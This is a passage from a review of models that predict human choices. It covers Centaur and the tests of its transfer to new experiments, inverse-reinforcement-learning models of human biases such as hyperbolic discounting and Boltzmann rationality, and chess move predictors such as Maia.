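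They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, which had already learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. They kept these parameters fixed and trained small additions called adapters. A layer of the network multiplies its input *X* by a grid of weights *W*, and an adapter adds a correction, whose strength α (alpha) sets:

output = *XW* + α*XL*₁*L*₂

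If *W* is 8,000 by 8,000, it contains 64 million numbers. *L*₁ is 8,000 by 8 and *L*₂ is 8 by 8,000, so together they contain 128,000. The smaller dimension, here 8, is the adapter's rank. The adapters increased the whole network's parameter count by 0.15%.

The training loss covered only the words that recorded a participant's choice. This is behaviour cloning that starts from a network already trained on ordinary text.

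### Tests inside and outside the training data

Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had left out of training, then on experiments absent from Psych-101. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per response, so lower scores are better.

| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Cognitive model | Source of the cognitive model's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
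| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | Training participants |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | Same game with the old story |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | A game with two options |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None | None |

A score of 0.51 means that Centaur gave participants' actual choices a geometric mean probability of 60%. A score of 0.61 corresponds to 54%.

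On the familiar experiments, Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with 14 cognitive and statistical models, most of them built for one kind of task. Centaur predicted better in almost every experiment. But each cognitive model had a single set of parameters fitted to all the training participants, so it predicted a new participant's choices as if they were an average person's. Centaur's parameters are also the same for everyone, but its input includes the participant's earlier choices, so it can predict that someone who has avoided risk twenty times will do so again.

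The new cover story is for the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular place, where a second choice may earn a reward. In Psych-101, spaceships travel to planets in search of treasure, while the test version uses magic carpets. One component of the cognitive model plans by working out where each first choice is likely to lead, and another favours choices that have earned rewards before. The model's parameters came from people who played the spaceship version. This is the fairest comparison because both models had learned from people playing the same underlying game.

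The third-option test is a less fair test of the theory. It used a game called Maggie's farm, but the cognitive model used parameters from the horizon task, which has two options. Random guessing among three options would score 1.10, so the cognitive model's 0.98 is barely better than chance. Parameter values can transfer badly even when a theory's structure is right. For example, if β is 0.1 and the options in a game typically differ by 20 points, the Boltzmann formula gives the better option a probability of 88%. In a game whose payoffs are a tenth as large, the same β gives only 55%, although people may care just as much about winning. Centaur also had more relevant training data, since Psych-101 includes games with more than three options as well as games with two.

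In the logical reasoning experiment, participants answered questions based on a law school admission test. Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept all logical reasoning studies out of the training data. They did not include a cognitive model because they saw no sensible way to build one from unrelated experiments. A language model can still make predictions in this case, but the fine-tuned model could be compared only with untuned Llama.

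These experiments were new to Psych-101, but Llama's pretraining data may have included published papers about them. Untuned Llama had the same pretraining, so this can't explain why fine-tuning improved the predictions. Centaur also predicted well in six more kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games. A version with 8 billion parameters did well on experiments similar to its training data but was less reliable on those that differed more.

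### Taking the task out of the prompt

A model can predict choices well without using the task at all. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where they judged that Centaur captured human behaviour best. They altered its input in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and did.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time.
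- They removed everything except the participant's sequence of choices.

When instructions were missing or misleading, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks, and better than untuned Llama on two. When given only the choices, it outperformed the cognitive models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

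The misleading instruction is weak evidence for this. Someone who obeyed it would press J every time, but the participant whose choices are recorded in the prompt did not, so a model that predicts people should base its predictions on the record. The choices-only result is more worrying, although the cognitive models were sometimes easy to beat. In one of the four tasks, where people learn which trees grow in which garden, the cognitive model had scored 0.91 (lower is better), worse than the 0.69 from random guessing. Centaur also did significantly better on every task with the original prompt, so it was using some of the information Liu and Ding had removed.

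Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also separated the effect of task information from that of choice history. Centaur could outperform cognitive models without any description of the task, but it did poorly on other tasks when the history was removed. Xie and Zhu attribute much of its advantage to patterns in the sequence of choices.

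Scores on the collection of nearly 10,000 gambles fit this explanation. Centaur scored 0.43 on individual choices (lower is better), while the cognitive model scored 0.66, close to chance. Yet a learned version of prospect theory had usually predicted the majority's choice correctly. People faced each gamble several times, so their last choice strongly predicts their next one, but prospect theory does not use previous choices.

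Past choices can help a model predict people because they contain indirect information about rewards. Someone who has picked the same option ten times in a row has probably found it rewarding. But a model that relies on past choices reacts late when the rewards change, like the network that relied on brake lights.

Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. The closest thing is a result in a later paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). On a set of new tasks, Centaur's predictions improved on its base model's by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is good evidence that something Centaur learned carries over, but a shortcut, such as a general expectation that people repeat themselves, would carry over too.

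*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a separate objection: it questions whether accurate prediction is evidence that Centaur works like the human mind. That matters for psychological theory, but a model could predict people well even if it works quite differently from a mind.

### When Centaur makes its own choices

If Centaur depends on a person's past choices, it should do worse when it has to generate the whole sequence itself. Namazova and colleagues tested this in three tasks. One was the game in which the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through, using data from a simulated learner. Centaur predicted the learner's next choice better than untuned Llama did. But when the models played the game themselves, Centaur reacted only weakly to the change and in some runs never switched, while Llama's switching was more like the learner's.

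In the horizon task, people make four choices as instructed and then either one or six free choices. They explore more when they have six, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices in this task about as well as a task-specific model. When Centaur played the task itself, it did not explore more with six free choices, and it did not improve over those choices as people do.

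Binz and colleagues had reported success on the same task. In their simulations, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. Average scores can match even if choices change differently over the course of the game, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the conflicting findings about exploration are harder to reconcile.

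Only the third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was absent from Centaur's training data. Players must discover whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes. The task-specific model was better than Centaur at both predicting and simulating people's choices. Centaur made far more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

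Here a structured model beat Centaur on a new experiment, but the comparison favours the structured model. Namazova and colleagues fitted their task-specific models to data from the tasks themselves, whereas Centaur had not been trained on data from people sorting these cards. On Maggie's farm, the cognitive model was the one without data from the test game.

### Which parts of the prompt the models use

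The tests by Liu and Ding and by Xie and Zhu covered only four experiments each. Oh and Gobet examined many more. They fine-tuned fourteen language models from four families on Psych-101, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. With eight of these models and 27 of the experiments, they removed information from the prompt in stages and measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

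retention = (chance score − score with the reduced prompt) / (chance score − score with the full prompt)

If chance scores 0.69, the full prompt 0.49 and the reduced prompt 0.59, retention is one half. Negative retention means the model does worse than guessing.

| Information in the prompt | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the full instructions | 0.84 |
| Past choices and the layout of each trial | −0.12 |
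| Past choices only | −0.26 |

In the third condition, vague phrases such as "some points" or "a shape" replaced the details of what participants saw and what happened after each choice. This step accounts for 75.7% of the total loss, removing the instructions for 12.5%, and removing the layout for the rest.

These results count against the strongest version of the shortcut claim, that past choices are all the models need. Removing the instructions does little harm, as Liu and Ding found. The accuracy that Xie and Zhu obtained from past choices holds for the two sequential tasks they examined, but not for the average experiment.

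Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. In one, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and each trial is independent of the others. Shuffling hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In the other, people choose between money now and money later, and each offer depends on the previous answer. Shuffling changed the predictions in this experiment, where the order carried information.

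Scores below chance suggest that the altered prompts misled the models as well as depriving them of information. A model trained from the start on past choices alone might do much better, so the experiment shows what information these models use but not how well past choices alone could predict new ones. The models were also smaller than Centaur, so the results may not apply to it.

More importantly for transfer, all 27 experiments came from Psych-101. A model can learn exactly how people respond to the pictures or payouts in a familiar task without learning how they will respond to those in a new one. Using the right information therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will transfer well. Oh and Gobet tested transfer with other data.

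### Similar scores on old experiments, different scores on new ones

This test used 18 experiments from Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101. The main comparison covers the same eight models, which come from two families and are similar enough to compare by size. On familiar experiments, the models' scores ranged from 0.509 to 0.537, a difference of 0.028. On the new experiments, they ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, a difference of 0.244. The largest model in each family was clearly the best.

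Model size made little difference on familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur if its adapters had a rank of at least 32, and whether a model was fine-tuned mattered about ten times more than its size. Testing only on new participants would therefore have given almost no reason to choose a large model.

All fourteen fine-tuned models predicted the familiar experiments better than the best untuned model, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters. Only three beat that model on the new experiments, and all three were versions of Qwen3, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

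That count understates the benefit of fine-tuning because it compares many small models with a large one. Each of the eight main models predicted the new experiments better than its own untuned version, by about 0.10 on average. The gain on familiar experiments was 0.19, so very roughly half of the benefit carried over. The count also depends on three experiments that produced large errors because people could answer with a wide range of numbers. On the other 15 experiments, five fine-tuned models beat the untuned Qwen3.

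The table breaks down each model's results by kind of experiment, which helps show where the benefit carried over. Each score is the share of the possible improvement over guessing that the model achieved, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

| New experiments | Fine-tuned Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Fine-tuned Qwen3, 14 billion | Untuned Qwen3, 14 billion | Centaur, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
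| Learning which option pays (4) | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Two-step tasks (2) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Other decisions (2) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Language, attention and arithmetic (7) | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Psych-101 contains many games in which people learn which option gives rewards, and several versions of the two-step task. On new experiments of these kinds, even the smallest fine-tuned Qwen3 did better than an untuned model more than twenty times its size. It did much worse on language, attention and arithmetic. Psych-101 concentrates on learning and decision-making, so the models had seen fewer examples of these tasks and probably depended more on what they had learned in pretraining.

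Fine-tuning sometimes made models worse. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's letters while ignoring the colour the word spells. Fine-tuning raised the error on this task from 0.28 to 0.63 for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, but lowered it from 0.21 to 0.15 for the largest Qwen3. It also made most of the eight models worse at school mathematics and formal planning problems, which could limit how well they predict people in tasks that need those skills.

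Recording more people in the same experiments is unlikely to help much. The last doubling of the training data improved the 14-billion-parameter model's score on familiar experiments by only 0.008. Oh and Gobet kept all 160 experiments in every version of the training set, so they could not measure the effect of adding new kinds of experiment, which they suspect matters more. The lottery studies are consistent with this, since flexible models failed worst when their training data lacked a whole kind of lottery.

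### No theory to compare with

None of these results on new experiments shows whether a language model predicts people better than a structured model. Oh and Gobet could compare their models only with one another, with untuned models and with Centaur, because no scores from cognitive models exist for Psych-201.

That leaves three direct comparisons on experiments absent from Centaur's training data: the magic carpets, Maggie's farm and card sorting. Centaur predicted people's choices better in the first two, where the cognitive model's parameters came from another experiment. The task-specific model predicted them better in the third, where it was fitted to data from the task itself. Three tasks are too few to tell how much a theory's structure matters apart from having the right data.

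The missing scores would be easy to obtain for some of the 18 experiments. For the two-step tasks, for example, researchers could use the same hybrid model of planning and habit as in the magic-carpet test, with parameters from the older experiments. They could then fit the hybrid to a few participants in the new experiment and score it again, to see how much of any failure came from outdated parameters. For a fair comparison, the language model would need the same participants' data. For arithmetic or word games, researchers would first have to decide which theory to base the predictions on.

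### Newer models and different people

The Psych-201 dataset contains 25.9 million responses from about 208,000 people and covers more children and more countries than its predecessor. Binz and colleagues used it to compare language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a helpful assistant. The base models almost always predicted people better than their post-trained versions did. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models.

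Newer generations of base models predicted people better than older ones, but the gap between base models and assistants also widened. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Assistants tend to give less varied answers, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because their most likely answer also matched people's choices less often. The gap was largest for reasoning and language tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite human biases the base model had learned. As with the board-game planners, being better at a task can make a model worse at predicting people.

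Binz and colleagues used the same data to test whether describing a person improves predictions. They added details such as age, gender, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses to the prompt. Predictions hardly changed, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, even in experiments where behaviour is known to differ with age. The prompt already contained the person's earlier choices, which may have made the description redundant. Even so, the result gives little reason to think that a model can handle response shift just because the prompt states that the new participants are older or live elsewhere.

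Models trained on other records of behaviour do not necessarily predict people well in the Psych-101 experiments. Oh and Gobet tested two such models from 2025 on Psych-101. Be.FM was trained on economic games, personality questionnaires and behavioural science papers, and Socrates on 2.9 million responses to 210 social science experiments. The 8-billion-parameter Be.FM improved on some kinds of task that resembled its training data, but its average score of 0.99 was worse than the 0.92 of an untuned Llama of the same size.

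The larger version of Socrates scored 8.65, which means it gave people's actual choices an average probability of less than one in 5,000. An error this large probably comes more from a mismatch in answer format than from how the model represents human behaviour. Oh and Gobet point out that Socrates was trained to predict how answers are distributed across a population with a given background, while Psych-101 requires a model to predict one person's successive choices.

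Researchers are also extending the approach beyond standard laboratory tasks. HumanLLM (2026) was trained on social media posts and product reviews, and *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) applies models such as Centaur to how people understand code.

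## How are systematic human errors modelled, and do those models carry over?

Centaur and similar language models learn the mistakes people make from data on human behaviour. A planning-based model predicts only the kinds of mistakes its designers include, and most designers include only random ones. Under the Boltzmann formula, each mistake is independent of the last.

People often repeat the same error. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) imagine a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A Boltzmann-rational model that knows the lengths of the routes treats these walks as four separate mistakes and still predicts B for the fifth day. Lowering β would only move the prediction closer to an even split, although this walker is very predictable. Inferring that the walker likes route A would correct the prediction, but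 whether that inference still predicts the walker's route after roadworks or a change of job depends on why the walker took route A.

### One choice, three explanations

Suppose someone takes $10 in cash now over a $15 gift card tomorrow. A modeller wants to predict what the same person would choose if both rewards were delayed by five days.

One explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *r* that is *d* days away is worth *r* / (1 + *d*) today. Another is discounting at a constant rate, such as halving a reward's value for each day of delay. A third is that the person doesn't mind waiting but prefers cash and values the card at only $8.

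| Explanation | Cash now | Card tomorrow | Cash in five days | Card in six days | Predicted later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting | 10 | 7.50 | 1.67 | 2.14 | Card |
| Constant-rate discounting | 10 | 7.50 | 0.31 | 0.23 | Cash |
| Preference for cash | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | Cash |

All three explain the first choice, and the two kinds of discounting give the same values. The two differ only when the delay changes. Under hyperbolic discounting, an extra day matters much less after a five-day wait than after none, so the person switches to the card. Discounting at a constant rate shrinks both rewards by the same factor when both move five days away, so it can never reverse their order.

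This is a covariate shift because the same person faces different delays. If every recorded choice was between a reward today and one tomorrow, the data could not distinguish hyperbolic from constant-rate discounting, however many choices were recorded.

When the fifth day arrives, the hyperbolic discounter again chooses between cash now and a card tomorrow, and takes the cash after all. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built planners that reverse their preferences in this way. The planners multiply each future reward by 1 / (1 + *kd*), where *d* is the delay and *k* sets how impatient the person is. The modeller must also decide whether the person expects the reversal. A *naive* planner assumes that its later self will keep to today's priorities, while a *sophisticated* one predicts the change and plans around it.

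In their example, the shortest path to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. The naive walker sets out for the café but gives in to temptation at the shop. The sophisticated walker takes a longer path to avoid the shop. No fixed taste explains the naive walker's path, because another branch of the same doughnut chain was closer to the starting point. A model that ignores temptation has to treat the walk to the farther shop as noise. If it infers that the walker wants doughnuts, it will also make wrong predictions where the route to the café doesn't pass a doughnut shop.

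Evans and colleagues then tested their model on three outings by one walker, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The model gave a 0.59 probability that the walker preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Like the AGENT videos, the experiment tested how people explain behaviour rather than how they act themselves.

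### Beliefs, dynamics, horizon and search

Hyperbolic discounting changes the values in a planner. Modellers can also put an error in other parts:

| Part of the planner | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Future rewards lose value too quickly at first | Giving in to the doughnut shop |
| Beliefs | The person is wrong about the current situation | Walking to a noodle shop that has closed |
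| Dynamics | The person is wrong about what an action will do | Underestimating how far a spacecraft will drift |
| Horizon | The person ignores rewards more than a few steps away | Settling for a small reward nearby |
| Search | The person stops looking before finding a good plan | Using the only key on the wrong door |

How an error carries over to new conditions should depend on which part of the decision process it affects. A walker's false belief about a noodle shop ends when they read the sign on its door. A wrong idea of how a spacecraft drifts affects landings at every site. A short planning horizon does no harm on maps where the best reward is close, so fitting a model to behaviour on those maps can't reveal it.

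*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) models the illusion of control, an error in people's beliefs about dynamics, by raising the true probability of each outcome to a power *n* and rescaling the results to sum to one. If an action works 70% of the time and *n* is 2, the modelled person believes it works 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84% of the time. The planner then finds the best action under these beliefs, so it predicts that the person will take risks a better-informed person would avoid.

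In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model errors as the result of limited search. Their simulated person examines a limited, random number of possible future states, follows the most promising partial plan without slips, and plans again when it runs out. The model still uses the Boltzmann formula, but to choose which state the person examines next.

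In a maze where each key opens one door and the person wants one of three gems, a short-sighted plan can use up a key needed later and put the gem out of reach. A Boltzmann-rational model of actions assigns a fairly high probability to walking back for a forgotten key under any goal, because it assumes people undo their steps at random. The return trip therefore changes the model's estimate of the goal only a little, whereas an observer would take it as strong evidence of which gem the person wants.

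Eight people watched ten such journeys and judged which gem the person was after. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited-search model's and 0.51 with the Boltzmann model's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their model on mazes that five real people had navigated. Three-quarters of the way through, the gem it rated most likely was correct 79% of the time, compared with 73% for simulated people who planned exactly as the model assumes. When the task was to spell one of five possible words from blocks, it was right 73% of the time for real people and 87% for simulated ones. The model could therefore infer goals despite some mismatch with human planning, but five people are a small sample, and the test did not measure how well the model predicts moves.

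### Why behaviour alone does not reveal a bias

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a person's biases cannot be inferred from behavioural data without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

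Consider someone who eats a doughnut every day. At least four descriptions fit perfectly:

- The person likes doughnuts and chooses well.
- The person hates doughnuts and always chooses the worst option.
- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The person wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation.

More observations of the same kind can't show which description is right, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person does in every state. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either. The first three descriptions need little more than the record of behaviour, so they are close to the shortest possible. The fourth is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each setting, though Armstrong and Mindermann give an informal argument for this rather than a proof.

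The ambiguity is a bigger problem for a machine meant to help people than for one that only predicts them. A helper that used the second description, in which the doughnut-eater always chooses the worst option, would take the doughnuts away. The second description predicts as well as the first while the person's rewards stay the same, but it fails when the rewards change in a known way. If a friend offers the doughnut-eater $50 to skip a day, the second description predicts that they will refuse the money.

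*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a more encouraging proof that an inferred reward can transfer to new environments, even when the data do not fully determine it, if the person acts in several environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that any such guarantee needs an assumption about how the person plans. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a more cautious approach, examining which actions remain possible in new conditions under every world model that fits the behaviour so far. It is about predicting AI systems, but the same uncertainty exists for people.

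### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases with as few assumptions as possible. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which takes in a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Once the network has learned how a person plans, a training algorithm can adjust the reward until the network's output matches the person's behaviour on a new map.

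To get around the ambiguity, one version first trained on 7,000 maps where the rewards were known. Another assumed that people are close to optimal, so it started with a network that had learned to plan well, then fitted the planner and the rewards together. Shah and colleagues tested both on 12 kinds of simulated person, including naive, sophisticated, short-sighted and overconfident ones. They scored each version by how much reward a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred goals.

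On average, the two versions earned 89.5% and 86.4% of the maximum. A network trained to imitate a Boltzmann-rational person earned 79.7%, and one trained to imitate an optimal person earned 67.0%. Learning the bias therefore helped, but using a network as the planner lowered the score. With an optimal simulated person, an exact planner earned 98.1%, about ten points more than the learned ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning. Their full results are less one-sided, because the same exact planner earned only 8.7% with a person who was optimal apart from random slips.

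They also measured how well each method predicted the simulated person's moves after the walls had changed position but the rewards had not. These are the results for the optimal person:

| Method | Reward earned from inferred goals | Moves predicted after the walls changed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner, starting from good planning | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, trained first on known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
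| Learned planner with no such help | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Many squares have several equally good moves, which keeps all the prediction scores low, but the best predictor had still learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. The method that was best at inferring goals predicted moves little better than a random choice among the five available. The network with no help could use its "reward" as an arbitrary code for behaviour. That was enough to predict moves after the walls changed, but it gives no reason to expect good predictions if the person's goals changed. Accurate prediction after one kind of change is therefore weak evidence that a model has separated goals from biases. All of these people were simulated, so the study also does not show how well the method would work on real people.

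### How wrong can the error model be?

No model of human error will be exactly right, and Hong and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a slightly wrong one can lead to badly wrong conclusions about what people want. They prove that for any set of recorded continuous actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is artificial, because this person behaves oddly at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

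Their second theorem rules such people out. It assumes, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes someone less inclined to choose it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Then the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most

(2 / *c*) × average divergence between the model and the person

The divergence measures how much their action probabilities differ in the states the person visits, and *c* measures how strongly behaviour depends on the reward. Halving the divergence halves the limit. If people would act much the same whatever they wanted, *c* is small and the guarantee is weak.

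Hong and colleagues checked this with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. Players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A model that assumes skilful flying can wrongly treat these crashes as evidence of where the player wanted to land. The inferred position of the pad steadily became more accurate as the researchers blended the skilful model with a behaviour-cloning model of the players. This is an easy case because the unknown reward was a single number and the cloned model stood in for the real players.

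The guarantee also does not cover behaviour in new conditions. It limits the error in the reward, but Hong and colleagues point out that some environments can amplify a small error into a large difference in behaviour. They could not limit that difference without knowing the new environment.

A bias can help an observer who knows about it infer a person's rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a person near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from their behaviour. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. The paper also found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference more than the irrationality itself did.

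Three papers from 2026 relax some of the usual assumptions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* replaces the single β with a separate one for each feature of a task. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup might take care to keep it upright but overlook how close it passes to a laptop. With a single β, the robot would infer that the person doesn't mind the cup passing close to the laptop. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* drops the assumption that a person's policy stays fixed, so it can infer rewards from someone who is still learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* allows people to look further ahead in some situations than in others. Each change lets a model represent more people, but a more flexible model of planning can also fit the same behaviour to more rewards, which makes the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann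 described harder to resolve.

### Predicting a habit without naming the bias

Laidlaw and Dragan's own solution does not require anyone to identify the bias. They apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of individual trajectories:

P(policy) = exp(β × expected reward of the policy) / Z

Under this model, people are more likely to have better policies, but each person sticks to the policy they have. The model can therefore learn from what the person has already done. In the example of the two routes, suppose that B is better by one unit, β is 1, and a person with either habit follows it nine days in ten. At first the model gives the habit of taking A a probability of 0.27. If the person takes A on the first four days, those choices are 6,561 times as likely under the habit of taking A as under the habit of taking B. The model then gives the habit of taking A a probability close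 to 1, and predicts A for the fifth day with a probability of 0.9. Boltzmann rationality would still predict A with a probability of 0.27.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on the recorded Overcooked games of Carroll and colleagues. They could not list every possible policy, so they trained a network to turn a random list of numbers into a policy, and rewarded it for producing good and varied policies. In three kitchens, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted people's moves no better than chance. The policy distribution did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, although it was not trained on any human games beforehand and had to learn each player's habits within a game of less than three minutes.

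The clone had trained on other games in the same kitchens, so the comparison did not test it under changed conditions. The policy distribution should do better in a new kitchen, because it needs only the rules and the score, while the clone would need new recordings. Laidlaw and Dragan did not test this. They also computed a separate distribution for each kitchen, so what the model learned about a player in one kitchen did not improve its predictions in the next. By contrast, a correct model of a specific bias, such as hyperbolic discounting, can predict how a person will act in a situation where nobody has yet observed them.

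### Do networks keep people's errors in new positions?

An end-to-end predictor can reproduce a bias that no researcher has described. Chess is a good place to look for such biases because players make many mistakes and strong engines can identify them. Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia in 2020 by training nine networks on online games, one for each skill band. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced these with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input and was trained on 169 million games.

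The table shows how often each model's top prediction was the move a person played. Leela is an engine that learned chess by playing itself, without human games. Its figures are for the version labelled 1500, the best of three at predicting people.

| Model | Players rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
| Maia for players rated 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
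| Maia for players rated 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Leela is an engine that simply tries to win. Both Maia networks in the table predict weaker players much better than Leela does, so they have learned something about human play beyond what makes a good move. But the network for players rated 1100 is worse than Leela at predicting the strongest players. These players have lost their beginners' habits, which is a response shift, and the network still predicts those habits.

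Maia-2 avoids the problem because it is trained on games from the full range of skill and takes each player's rating as an input. Its predictions also change more plausibly with skill. In 27% of positions, the probability it gives to the correct move rises steadily with the player's rating, compared with 1% for the original networks. All of these models still predict mistakes less well than good moves, though Maia-2 usually gives a higher probability to the blunders people made than the older Maia for players rated 1900 does.

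These test games come from the same website as the training games. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) examined how Maia chooses moves in less familiar positions. (The title refers to teams of a human and a chess program, not to the language model Centaur.) They paired the 1900 version of Maia with Leela against a third engine. Whenever the two programs recommended different moves, one was picked at random, which led to positions that a human player might not have reached. Shoresh and Loewenstein then compared 10,000 pairs of conflicting recommendations against a list of known human tendencies.

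Maia showed most of the human tendencies. It captured pieces, gave check and castled more often than Leela, and it moved knights, bishops and queens more often, as chess teachers recommend. It also made fewer moves along the edges of the board. But people tend to overlook backward moves, and Maia did not avoid them any more than Leela did.

The check can't show whether Maia lost this last bias in unfamiliar positions or never learned it, because Shoresh and Loewenstein did not report the same measurements for ordinary human games. They also compared Maia with an engine, not with people in the same positions. A tendency to capture is also not necessarily an error. Asking human players to move in a sample of these positions would show whether Maia still predicts human mistakes accurately there.

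Hand-written chess knowledge may still improve predictions of players' moves. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple learned models outperform Maia in openings when their inputs track textbook strategies such as controlling the centre. Textbook advice is most likely to apply in openings, so the advantage may not extend to the rest of the game. Adding a planner's search to a network can make its predictions worse. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), tree search reduced the move accuracy of a version of Maia-2 by 18.7% on average, although Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which carefully restrained search improved predictions.

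Like the policy distribution, networks can learn one person's habits. Earlier methods needed about 5,000 of a player's games to improve Maia's predictions by adjusting it to that player. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) raised prediction accuracy by more than 1.9 percentage points with 20 games, by starting from similar players the model had already learned to predict.

Maia-3 is the latest model in the series, and *Matilda* (2026) calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduced Maia-3, trains and tests it on fast games from the same website and leaves out moves made when players were short of time. *Otter* (2026) instead gives its network the clock and the preceding moves. The network predicted 47.6% of moves from the position alone and 55.2% with the extra information. If a model isn't given the clock, a tired guess with five seconds left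 looks like random error, and a switch to faster games looks like a response shift, just as the drivers' unrecorded lateness did at the amber light.

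## What does each kind of model leave out about people?

When a model fails to predict a chess move, the player may have blundered at random, or the model may lack something that influenced the choice, such as how much time the player had left. A single wrong prediction looks the same in both cases. To learn what a model leaves out, researchers have to separate the errors a better model could avoid from the random ones.

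### Finding the gaps in a theory with a network

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) proposed a way to find what a theory leaves out. They train a flexible network on a large data set, fit the theory to the same data, and look for the cases where their predictions differ most. If the network predicts well in those cases and the theory does not, the theory is missing a predictable pattern in people's behavior.

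In a large data set, the biggest differences between the theory's predictions and people's answers are mostly noise. Suppose 70% of a population would answer yes to a question. If only 20 people answer it, the recorded share will typically be off by about ten percentage points, and among thousands of such questions a few will be off by 30. A network combines information from similar questions, so its prediction can be closer to the true share than the recorded answers are.

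The algebra shows when this works. If σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, then on average

(data − theory)² = (truth − theory)² + σ²

(network − theory)² = (truth − theory)² + (network − truth)² + 2 × (truth − theory) × (network − truth)

The network is the better guide when the last two terms of the second line sum to less than σ². Nobody can check this directly because the truth is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues assumed the data set was large enough once the network predicted better than the theory.

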